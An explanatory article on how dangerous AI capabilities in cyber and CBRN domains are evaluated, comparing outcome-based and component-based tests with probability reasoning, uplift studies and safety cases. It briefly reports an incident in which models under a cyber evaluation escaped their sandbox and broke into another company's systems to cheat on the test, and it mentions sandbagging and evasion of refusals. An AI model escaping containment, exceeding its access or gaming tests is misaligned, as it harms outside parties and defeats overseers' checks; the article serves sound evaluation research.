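# Outcome-based and component-based evaluation of dangerous AI capabilities

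## What does it mean to score an outcome or a component?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most concern cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. AI companies run these evaluations on new models, usually before release, and publish the results in model reports or system cards. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also run their own tests.

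Evaluation results matter because companies have tied decisions to them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes the safety policies that companies adopted around the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 as nested if-then commitments. If a model's capabilities cross a stated threshold, the company promises to apply stated safeguards, which may include withholding the model from the public. Nearly all the published policies set such thresholds for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities. Someone therefore has to judge, largely from test scores, whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that judgement depends a good deal on what the tests score.

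An outcome-based evaluation scores whether a whole misuse scenario, or a safe stand-in for it, is completed. A component-based evaluation scores one capability or step that a misuse scenario needs. In cybersecurity, an outcome-based test might place a model at the edge of a mock company network and record whether it obtains a protected file at the far end. A component-based test might give the same model a piece of faulty code and record whether it finds the flaw.

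### A pathway in four steps

Both approaches rest on some picture of how the harm would come about. A threat pathway is the sequence of steps, with any alternative routes, by which a given actor could cause a given harm. Published pathways differ in how finely they cut the sequence. In a brief on biological tests, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses six steps: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. For the purpose of comparing the two approaches, four abstract steps are enough:

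1. **Plan.** The actor chooses a method and works out what it requires.
2. **Acquire.** The actor obtains the materials, equipment or access.
3. **Build.** The actor makes the weapon or tool and gets it to work.
4. **Deliver.** The actor uses it against the target.

There may be more than one way to complete a step. For example, an actor who buys a finished tool skips most of Build. A component-based evaluation of this pathway might score Build alone, by checking whether a model can find the error in a failed laboratory experiment. An outcome-based evaluation would begin at Plan and count a success only if Deliver, or a harmless substitute for it, also succeeds. Combining four separate scores into one for the whole pathway requires some probability theory and assumptions about how the steps depend on one another.

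The words "a given actor" matter in the definition because a model's effect depends on the resources the actor already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares those resources to a partly built ladder, with AI supplying some of the missing rungs. A state laboratory starts with expertise, equipment and staff, while a novice starts with almost nothing, so the same model can bring the laboratory close to causing the harm and still leave the novice far from it.

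### Who performs the task

The evaluator chooses whether to score a step or the whole scenario, and separately chooses whether the model works alone or a person works with its help. Combining these choices gives four kinds of test, so a component test can involve people and an outcome test can be run on a model alone. The Frontier Model Forum's biology brief makes a similar distinction between tests of the model itself and controlled studies of what people achieve with it.

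| | Scores one step | Scores the whole scenario |
|---|---|---|
| **The model works alone** | Question sets | Autonomous attack simulations |
| **A person works with the model** | Human trials on single tasks | Human trials of a whole procedure |

Question sets are the cheapest of the four and appear in many model reports. Some consist of multiple-choice questions about biology or chemistry. Others require written answers to practical problems, such as why a virology experiment went wrong, with professionals' scores for comparison. The top left cell also includes small exercises other than questions. In a "capture the flag" challenge, which evaluators have borrowed from hacking competitions, the model has to exploit a weakness in a program to reach a hidden piece of text.

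In a human trial, the evaluator randomly assigns participants to work with the model or with ordinary tools such as internet search, then compares the groups. CSIS reports a study of a single task in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (a set of laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus, compared with participants who had only the internet. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded.

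Autonomous attack simulations put the model in a simulated computer environment where it has to link many actions together without human guidance. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) prefers these multi-step exercises to static knowledge checks because they reveal skills that a quiz cannot, such as chaining actions and making decisions with partial information. Cybersecurity suits this kind of test because an entire operation can take place on computers.

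Testing a whole biological procedure usually requires people to carry it out in a laboratory. CSIS contrasts the protocol-writing result with a trial of 153 participants in a wet laboratory, where people handle liquids and living material. The trial found that AI had no significant effect on completing a multi-stage procedure. The two findings are compatible because writing instructions belongs to Plan and carrying them out belongs to Build. But the trial used models from mid-2025, so its result applies only to those models, and it may have been too small to detect an effect.

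Human trials are also hard to run well. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about these randomised controlled trials (RCTs). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that recurring difficulties in those interviews included models that change quickly and a baseline that shifts as participants get used to AI.

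### How much of the outcome an outcome test contains

To avoid causing real harm, evaluators test dangerous capabilities with proxy tasks. A proxy task is a safe substitute for a harmful task, chosen because evaluators expect performance on it to predict performance on the harmful one. For example, a team might grow a harmless microbe instead of a dangerous one, or attack a network built only for the test.

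Outcome-based tests rely on proxies too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes two methods similar to component-based and outcome-based evaluation. A "bottleneck assessment" tests for a specific capability whose absence is thought to hold attackers back, and a "threat simulation assessment" runs through substantial segments of a scenario. The Forum calls simulations the most realistic strategy, but notes that they often use proxies and that the set-up of a rigorous trial removes obstacles a real attacker would face. Participants receive a goal, a laboratory and materials. Such a trial covers a whole laboratory procedure with several stages, but only the Build step of the four-step pathway.

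So the two approaches differ in degree, in how many consecutive steps the test covers and how much the performer has to carry from one to the next without help. The Forum concedes that the line between its two methods is not always precise. An evaluator may blur it further by giving partial credit for the steps completed in an unfinished scenario, because the simulation then yields some information about components as well.

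Realistic tests have drawbacks too. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) discusses a test of whether a model can find new software vulnerabilities. The evaluator gives the model a program with a known flaw. The model may recall the solution if a description of the flaw was in its training data, or may look it up if it has internet access. The evaluator can prevent the lookup by cutting off the internet, but real attackers are online, so each version of the test is a proxy for something slightly different.

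These tests normally stop short of harm, with at least one accidental exception. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real conditions and that, after such containment failures, evaluators should not try to make them do so.

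### Uplift and bottlenecks

The danger a model adds depends on its uplift, which is how much better an actor performs with the model than the same actor would with other available tools. A model that answers every question in a set correctly gets a high score but provides no uplift if a search engine would have served the actor equally well. Human trials can measure uplift directly because they include a comparison group. When the model works alone, the evaluator has to infer uplift from what the actor could have done without it.

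Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds that researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, count any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK institute ties uplift studies to bad actors and harmful real-world tasks. Anthropic also focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks but gives no methodological definition, and OpenAI has used the term for changes in performance from one model version to the next. This last usage measures a different quantity, since a new model may beat its predecessor on every test yet add little for an actor who already had the predecessor. The paper also notes that many capability thresholds do not specify whether the human baseline includes AI assistance, an omission that grows more serious as older models become ordinary tools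 for everyone.

There is also some dispute about what a trial should produce. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out its protocol on volunteers and concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies. It argues that the studies should instead describe how AI changes what people do, because regulators do not currently face a single go or no-go decision. That may be right for regulators, but developers' if-then policies do require a yes-or-no answer.

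Help from a model matters most at a bottleneck, a step that limits whether the actor succeeds. Where the bottleneck lies depends on the actor. Gekker and colleagues give the example of software developers who work at a power plant or similar site and decide to attack it. They can already program and already know the site, so a model that writes ordinary code or researches the target from outside adds nothing critical. Help with moving from one machine to another through the internal network could be critical, so the evaluator would do better to test that.

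### Thresholds, and evidence on either side of them

The "stated line" in a developer's policy is a capability threshold, which is a level of capability set in advance at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's researchers identify the level at which misuse could occur and map it to a measurable score on a suite of tests. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold that is convenient to measure, is strongly connected to the threat, and lets experts agree on whether a model has crossed it. For the insider at the power plant, they suggest setting the threshold at a model that can produce malicious code and move through the network with a high probability of escaping standard security software.

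A test result can be used for rule-out, as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, or for rule-in, as evidence that it has one. An easy test can provide strong evidence for rule-out but only weak evidence for rule-in. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives an invented example. A developer declares beforehand that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting will be strong evidence against expert-level ability. Science undergraduates score 60%, and the test is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores lower is very unlikely to have expert-level ability. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the capability, and more testing is needed.

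For the strongest models, ruling out dangerous capabilities has become harder than confirming them. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This is too strong a claim for weak models, since failing an easy test is evidence of weakness, but strong models no longer fail the easy tests. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive evaluation it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

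### Capability, tendency and safeguards

All of this concerns what a model can do, which is separate from what it tends to do. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, where a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm, from misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. An obedient model can be dangerous if its user is malicious, and a model that breaks rules may be too weak to do much damage. The Hugging Face intrusion involved both the skill to break in and a disregard for the test's limits.

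Safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or blocking those requests with filters, do not remove the model's underlying ability. Shah and colleagues treat capability evaluations as a test of whether safeguards are necessary, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, as a test of whether they are sufficient. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, likewise treats dangerous capability as a potential for harm. Whether harm follows also depends on the user's intent, the setting in which the model runs and any filtering of its output.

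A model that refuses a question gets the same zero as one that does not know the answer or one that underperforms on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. A low score from a model with all its safeguards in place is weak evidence that it lacks the capability, because users often find ways around refusals after release. Many developers therefore test versions with refusals reduced by training or removed.

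### Outcomes in the policy, components in the evidence

Developers tend to word their thresholds as outcomes. The Frontier Model Forum gives as a typical example the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy CBRN weapons. "Create and deploy" covers all four steps of the pathway, from Plan to Deliver. But much of the evidence developers use to judge whether a model meets such a threshold comes from question sets and single tasks, which are in the left-hand column of the grid.

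In a passage of its safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Meta acknowledges that its threat scenarios describe "an essential part of the end-to-end pathway" and says that its tests establish whether a model uniquely enables that part. If a model does, Meta promises further analysis of whether the catastrophe is achievable or whether other barriers still prevent it. Meta must then judge steps that the original test did not cover. The Frontier Model Forum considers a version of this problem to be among the most difficult in component testing, namely deciding how well a model must perform on one task before the barrier to the whole harm has meaningfully fallen.

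## What can component scores show about the whole outcome?

Suppose an evaluator tests the same actor, working with the same model, separately on Plan, Acquire, Build and Deliver, and gets a success rate for each. Probability theory gives an exact formula for how often that actor would complete the whole pathway, but separate tests do not quite measure the quantities it requires.

### The product rule

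When every step is necessary, the actor succeeds only by completing all four, and the probability of success is a product:

P(success) = P(Plan) × P(Acquire, given Plan) × P(Build, given Plan and Acquire) × P(Deliver, given Plan, Acquire and Build)

The word "given" marks a conditional probability, here the chance that an actor completes a step after completing all the earlier ones. An example with 1,000 attempts and invented scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 shows why the terms multiply. In this example, 900 attempts get past Plan, 80% of those (720) get past Acquire, half of the 720 (360) get past Build, and a fifth of the 360 (72) get past Deliver. The probability of success is 72 in 1,000, or 0.072.

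The formula holds however the steps depend on one another, because the conditional probabilities already account for that dependence. The evaluator makes assumptions when replacing those probabilities with scores from separate tests.

The score first has to be a probability of completing the step. A model that answers 80% of the questions in a set does not necessarily give an actor an 80% chance of completing Acquire. Even a success rate on realistic tasks depends on which tasks the evaluator chose. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats each task as having its own probability of success for a given AI agent (a model that can take actions with software tools). The overall success rate is the mean of those probabilities, weighted by how often each task comes up. If the evaluator adds easy tasks, the score rises even though the agent has not changed.

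The evaluator also has to assume that the tests' starting points are realistic. When Build is tested separately, the actor receives a correct plan and the right materials, but a real actor begins with whatever the earlier steps produced. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "transport assumption" for the premise that, whatever has happened so far, an agent in real use does no better at any step than it did from the prepared starting points. The step tests do not check this premise.

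Finally, multiplying separate scores assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another. Differences between actors alone can break this assumption. Suppose half the actors are skilled. Skilled actors always complete Build and have a 40% chance of completing Deliver, while unskilled actors never complete either. Separate tests on the mixed group would still give 0.5 for Build and 0.2 for Deliver. But everyone who gets past Build is skilled, so the chance of Deliver given Build is 0.4, and the whole pathway succeeds with probability 0.144, twice the original figure.

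### Limits that hold without independence

An evaluator who does not know how the steps depend on one another can still put limits on the answer. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, explain the standard result, which carries the name of the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For n necessary steps, the probability of completing all of them is

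- at most the lowest score, and
- at least the larger of 0 and the sum of the scores minus (n − 1).

The upper limit is the lowest component score, since nobody completes the whole pathway more often than its hardest step. The lower limit depends on how often each step fails. A step with a score of 0.9, for example, fails in 10% of attempts. The overall success rate is lowest when no two steps fail in the same attempt, because each failure then ruins an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. The failure rates then add up, and subtracting their total from 1 gives the sum of the scores minus (n − 1), where n is the number of steps. If the failure rates add up to more than 1, every attempt could include a failure, so the lower limit is 0.

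In the example, the failure rates are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. They add up to 1.6, which is more than 1, so the lower limit is 0. The upper limit is 0.2, because Deliver works in only 20 out of 100 attempts. Everything else might also work in those 20 attempts, or Build might fail in all of them. The four scores alone cannot distinguish a pathway that never succeeds from one that succeeds a fifth of the time.

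The lower limit is rarely useful. With four steps, it stays at 0 unless the scores average more than 0.75. If all four scores were 0.9, the limits would be 0.6 and 0.9, and the product of the scores would be about 0.66. So an evaluator needs high scores at every step to be sure that the whole pathway is likely to succeed, but one low score is enough to cap its chance of success.

Knowing something about how the steps are related narrows the range. Ferson and colleagues give the example of machine parts with the same manufacturer and repair history, which are more likely to fail together than independent parts. If success at earlier steps can only raise the chance of success at later ones, the product is the lower limit, and the example pathway's chance of success lies between 0.072 and 0.2. General skill probably has this effect. Limited resources can have the opposite effect, since an actor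 who spends most of the money on Build has less left for Deliver. If success at earlier steps can only lower the chance of success at later ones, the range is 0 to 0.072.

### Which step changes the outcome most

Although its exact value is in doubt, the product is a good guide to where a model's help matters. Multiplying one term by any factor multiplies the whole product by the same factor. If a model raises Deliver from 0.2 to 0.6, the chance of success triples from 0.072 to 0.216. If it makes Plan perfect, the chance rises only to 0.08, because Plan had little room to improve. The table repeats the calculation for each step.

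| Step | Score | Chance of success if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | 0.080 |
| Acquire | 0.8 | 0.090 |
| Build | 0.5 | 0.144 |
| Deliver | 0.2 | 0.360 |

Deliver is the bottleneck for this actor. For an actor who already had a reliable way to deliver, it would be Build.

An average of the scores does not show any of this. The average here is 0.6, more than eight times the chance of success. Adding 0.1 to either Plan or Deliver raises the average by the same amount, but adding it to Plan raises the chance of success to 0.08, while adding it to Deliver raises it to 0.108. The average can even rise when the chance of success falls. A newer model that scored 1.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 would raise the average to 0.675 and lower the chance of success to 0.06.

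In practice, the scores may not even be in the same units. *FUSE* scores a model's knowledge of a hazardous field as a statistical estimate of ability, its resistance to attempts to talk it into helping as points on a marking scheme, and the usability of its harmful answers as a proportion paired with such points. It rejects adding them together. None of the three could replace the others either, because the correlations between them were only weak to moderate, from 0.33 to 0.56, across 12 commercial models in the chemical and biological domain.

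Small improvements also matter more on long pathways. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that a slight fall in an agent's error rate can greatly raise its success on a task with many steps, so that a new ability seems to appear suddenly. For example, an agent that completes each of 20 independent steps 90% of the time finishes the whole task about 12% of the time, but at 95% per step it finishes about 36% of the time. Step scores would have given some warning of this jump, which might surprise someone who looked only at outcome tests.

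### Retries and other routes

The 0.072 chance of completing the pathway is based on one attempt at each step. If the actor makes three independent attempts at Deliver, the probability that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the probability that at least one works is 0.488. Using 0.488 instead of the single-attempt probability of 0.2 raises the chance of completing the pathway to about 0.176.

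This calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success. But a score of 0.2 may also mean that one target in five is easy and the other four are impossible, in which case repeated attempts at the same target add nothing. The average success rate is the same in both cases. If the evaluator knows nothing about how the attempts are related, the chance that at least one of the three succeeds could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6.

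The actor may also be able to buy a finished tool instead of making one. Suppose that buying works 30% of the time, independently of whether the actor could have made the tool. Both routes then fail with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, which raises the score for Build from 0.5 to 0.65 and the chance of success to about 0.094. With three attempts at Deliver as well, the chance of success is about 0.228, more than three times the figure from the original four scores. When there are many routes, engineers list the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm, as analysts do in nuclear security.

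How much retries help depends on how much progress the actor loses by failing. An actor with a one-in-ten chance at each of four steps has a one-in-10,000 chance of completing all four in a single run. If every failure sends the actor back to the beginning, ten runs raise the chance to about one in 1,000. If the actor keeps whatever is finished and can try each step up to ten times, the chance is about 18%.

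Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out what this means for a model that fails every test, a record they call a "clean sheet". They use published results for two of Google's older models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Evaluators had split a task into four stages and run each model ten times from a prepared start at each stage, and every run failed. How many further attempts could such a model make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%? At 97.5% confidence, the forty failures cover at least 169 attempts if each failure wipes out all progress, but only 10 attempts if the model keeps its progress. (An attempt here is one try at one stage.)

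Even these figures hold only if the four stages cannot be bypassed, the model does not improve as it goes along, and no hidden factor makes several stages succeed together. For example, if every stage succeeds when one unmeasured circumstance is present and fails otherwise, and that circumstance is present a tenth of the time, each stage has a success rate of 0.1 and so does the entire task.

### Errors in both directions

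Component scores overstate danger when the steps are easier to do separately than to combine. An actor carrying out the whole pathway has to notice mistakes in the plan, carry the right details forward and recognise when a step is finished. A test of single steps may require none of this. If each of the three handovers in the pathway counts as an extra step with a success rate of 0.8, the chance of success drops from 0.072 to about 0.037.

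Evaluators can check for this gap. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses large tasks made up of independent smaller ones. In one, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and it can measure each block as many times as it likes, but the measurements are imprecise. The researchers separately test how accurately the model estimates the height of a single block. From its errors they predict how well it would build if it used that skill fully, then compare the prediction with how well it actually builds. If the model falls short, the smaller test overstated its performance on the whole task. An evaluator could do the same with a harmless version of a threat pathway, although a shortfall might come from inconsistent effort as well as from the difficulty of linking the steps.

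Component scores can also understate the chance of success when people, tools or retries fill the gaps. Suppose a model working alone scores 0.9, 0, 0.5 and 0.2 because it has no means of acquiring anything. The product is 0. But if the person using it can manage Acquire 80% of the time without help, the chance of success rises to 0.072. The formula should use the scores of the actor working with the model and everything else the actor has.

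Højmark and colleagues found this kind of underestimate when they tested the "milestone method", which Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had proposed for tasks at which agents rarely succeed. The evaluator divides a task into ordered subtasks, starts the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task. An agent that completes a task once in 10,000 attempts would need about 10,000 full runs, on average, to produce a single success. The milestone method can produce an estimate with far fewer runs.

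To see how accurate those estimates are, Højmark and colleagues ran agents, mostly using GPT-4o, on ten tasks involving programming, logic and mathematics, with 100 full runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. They first counted a full run as successful only if the agent gave the correct answer at every milestone in the prescribed order. By this standard, the true success rate fell outside the estimate's confidence interval for only one task. When they instead counted any run that ended with the right final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it.

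The agents had found ways to the answer that skipped or reordered the milestones. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks in which each subtask depended on the one before, which should have favoured the method, and they expect the bias to be worse in messier work such as fixing a large program. The models are old and the tasks were harmless, so the size of the error is weak evidence about misuse today. The direction of the error applies more generally, because a calculation that counts only one route misses every success by another.

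Adding expert help to a test does not solve the problem. In a second method from Phuong and colleagues, a human expert goes through several possible next actions, starting with the one the model was most likely to choose, and picks the first that makes progress. The further down the list the expert has to go, the lower the model's estimated chance of succeeding alone. But even when the expert always picks the model's most likely action, the formula gives each step a probability of one half. Ten such steps produce an estimate below one in 1,000, even though the model may have needed no help. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated success on all their tasks.

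### Ruling out an outcome from one failed step

Because of the upper limit, an evaluator may be able to show that a model is safe by testing only one well-chosen step, provided that the step is necessary, the actor has no substitute for it, and the evaluator tests it with full effort. For example, if an actor with the model almost never completes Deliver, then the actor almost never completes the pathway, whatever the other scores are and however the steps depend on one another.

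Evaluators can tell whether a component is necessary or has a substitute only if they know the possible routes to the outcome. Suppose the earlier actor, who can buy a tool 30% of the time, always fails at Build, even with the model's help. Multiplying the component scores gives zero, but the actor can still succeed by buying the tool, with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 0.043. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) apply the same requirement to proxy tasks in *Declare and Justify*, arguing that failure on a proxy is evidence of safety only if nobody could do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy. They add that evaluators must have considered every relevant way of causing the harm, and they want regulators to require developers to state and defend these assumptions.

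Full effort is harder to establish. Evaluators try to get the best performance out of a model through better instructions, software tools, extra training or more attempts, which they call "elicitation". In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that test results give only a lower bound on what a model can do. When a model fails a task, it may be unable to do it, or nobody may have found the right way to get it to, and there is no principled method for telling which.

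Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo's ability to exploit buffer overflows, a common software flaw in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. On the CyberSecEval 2 test, the model exploited 5% of these flaws. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better software tools, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. Using 0.05 for this step in the product rule would therefore have underestimated the model's single-attempt success rate by a factor of about 14.

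Scores just below a threshold can also understate what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every component test might pick up the missing skill from a user's examples or instructions. Multiplying the component scores compounds the error. If four scores of 0.4 should each have been 0.6, the estimate rises from about 0.026 to 0.13.

Some researchers treat their results as lower bounds. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) estimates models' knowledge of hazardous chemistry without access to versions that lack safeguards. It relies on multiple-choice questions, which the public versions almost never refused to answer. A model without safeguards could presumably answer every question that its public version gets right, so the public version's score is a lower bound. Such a score can show that a model has dangerous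 knowledge, but not that it lacks it.

Ruling in the whole outcome from component scores is also difficult, because success at Build shows only that Build is possible. One successful full run is enough to show that the outcome is possible under the test conditions. To infer from components that the whole pathway is likely to succeed, an evaluator needs high scores at every step or good evidence about how the steps depend on one another. The tests also have to resemble the real task. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that scores 60% on a set of cybersecurity questions will probably score about 60% on similar questions from that set, but could perform quite differently on a real system.

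### Can a few failed tasks establish inability?

One objection to rule-out is that no short list of failures could support such a broad claim. Duvenaud (2024) gives a deliberately silly example in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about work he did with a team at Anthropic. A model that could guess his password by looking at him would be frightening, but a model that can't may still be dangerous. He adds that many tests can be trivial or impossible depending on the set-up, so evaluators may not know whether they have tested the hard part of an attack. His team also tried to combine components, for instance by saying that a model was worrying only if it exceeded certain levels of hacking, planning and social engineering (manipulating people into giving access). He says this "became really a big mess" that they could not defend.

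Statistics also support his argument. After ten failures in a row, an evaluator can be 97.5% confident only that the true success rate is below about 31%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take nearly 370 failures in a row, and the result would still cover only one task with one set of tools.

A good inability argument rests on showing that the model fails badly at tasks much easier than causing the harm, rather than on the number of failures. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that capability tests can support a strong case when the developer demonstrates a large margin of safety. Its example is GPT-2, a weak language model from OpenAI. Better tools might improve GPT-2 somewhat, but it is so far from being able to cause a catastrophe that the improvement would not matter. The developer therefore wants to find a necessary step in the pathway where the actor's chance of success would stay near zero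 even if the test had missed much of the model's ability.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer might make such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer begins with the easiest ways to cause serious harm, each defined by an actor, a method and a target, such as a technical person with no security training finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. If the model cannot help with these, it is unlikely to help with anything harder. The developer then selects proxy tasks, explains why they are good substitutes for the real skills, and shows that the model does not raise the actor to the level of a more capable class of attacker.

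The template states the assumption behind each inference, for example that the list of attacks is complete or that the tasks are representative. It also has a place for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence. Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release to catch new kinds of attack, which nobody can list in advance. They avoid a numerical risk threshold because they think tying test results to one would suggest more rigour than the field can offer. The same caution applies when the product rule is used on real cases, because risk models then need a source for their probabilities.

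Barnett and Thiergart, who are sceptical of evaluations in general, concede part of this reply. For misuse, evaluators need to be better than attackers at finding what a model can do, but they don't have to find everything. They can also have advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state. The advantage mostly disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them.

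The objection defeats a rule-out claim based on a few failures by a small margin, but not one based on failure by a wide margin at a step the actor cannot avoid. The reply is strongest for weak models and poorly resourced actors, and it gets weaker as models improve. *Safety Cases* itself rates the approach as scaling poorly, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. Once a model passes the easy tests, its developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent the harm, which requires a different kind of evidence.

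## How are component capabilities chosen and tested?

Evaluators first pick a scenario, list its steps and look for bottlenecks, which are the steps that the actor cannot avoid. They then design a task to test each bottleneck. They also need a human result to compare the score with and a level that counts as passing.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this reasoning with sample text for a developer's report. The threat is a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. The developer assumes that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for such a group. A model that gave accessible, PhD-level advice on those techniques would therefore be worrying, so the developer tests laboratory troubleshooting. If the assumption is wrong, perhaps because such groups usually fail to obtain the materials,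 even an excellent test will measure the wrong thing.

### Choosing scenarios and listing their steps

In cybersecurity, evaluators can start from a record of real attacks. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a team at Google DeepMind analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued, along with files on past breaches. The team kept the seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, exploiting previously unknown software flaws, and two ways of inserting malicious code into websites.

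The team divided these attacks into the seven stages of the "Cyberattack Chain", a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares a malicious tool (weaponization), gets it to the target (delivery) and uses a weakness to run it (exploitation). The attacker then sets up lasting access (installation), controls the tool remotely (command and control) and steals or destroys something (actions on objectives).

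Much of this record concerns what known hacking groups asked Google's own model, Gemini, to do. Attackers who used another company's model, or ran one on their own computers, would not appear in it.

Biological attacks are too rare for such a record. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) note that, as far as they know, nobody who builds these tests has ever planned or carried out a biological attack. They relied on ten biosecurity experts instead. For bacterial threats alone, the experts produced 9 categories of activity, which divide into 27 elements and then into 117 tasks. The categories run from the decision to seek a weapon to avoiding discovery by the authorities, so they include operational steps that involve little biology. Because the steps often loop back or have alternatives, Ackerman and colleagues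 call the result a "schema" rather than a "chain".

### Finding the bottlenecks

Rodriguez and colleagues listed likely bottlenecks from the breach files, then asked ten offensive security experts at Google to check the list. The experts considered thirteen major attacks since 2010, including the WannaCry ransomware and the Equifax data breach. For each stage, they estimated the working days and money that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000. They called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

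| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |

The averages cover only thirteen attacks, and excluding one outlier, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, lowers the share for actions on objectives from 17.6% to 11.0%.

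The costs of the stages add up, while their probabilities of success multiply. If AI halved the cost of weaponization, the average attack would become about 18% cheaper, whereas making installation free would save only about 3%, which is a good reason to test weaponization first. However, an expensive stage does not always limit whether an actor succeeds. It may be slow but certain to work, while a stage that an expert completes quickly may be impossible for a novice. The survey asked what each attack would cost a skilled professional, so an amateur may struggle at different stages.

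Ackerman and colleagues had no cost data, so they asked their experts to classify each task as essential or helpful and to rate how much AI could assist with it, from "None" to "Extensive". They describe the ratings as subjective and used them mainly to decide which tasks needed more attention.

### Turning steps into tasks

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the model on 50 challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, a company that builds security evaluations. Each challenge required at least one bottleneck skill, and the model had to find a hidden flag in at most 30 commands. Some challenges involved one flaw on one machine, while others involved a simulated network.

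The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both that only tested following instructions, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. These percentages are consistent with 6 out of 15, 3 out of 10, 1 out of 9 and 1 out of 16. If those counts are right, one more success would have doubled either of the last two percentages.

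Rodriguez and colleagues link the model's best skill, avoiding detection, mainly to installation and command and control, which together account for less than 10% of the cost of the average attack. The model was therefore strongest at the stages where a skilled attacker had the least to save. They concluded that it lacked the skills to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They want the framework to produce a "cost differential score" showing how much cheaper a model makes an attack, but so far they have published success rates and a chart of potential savings without measuring the time or money saved.

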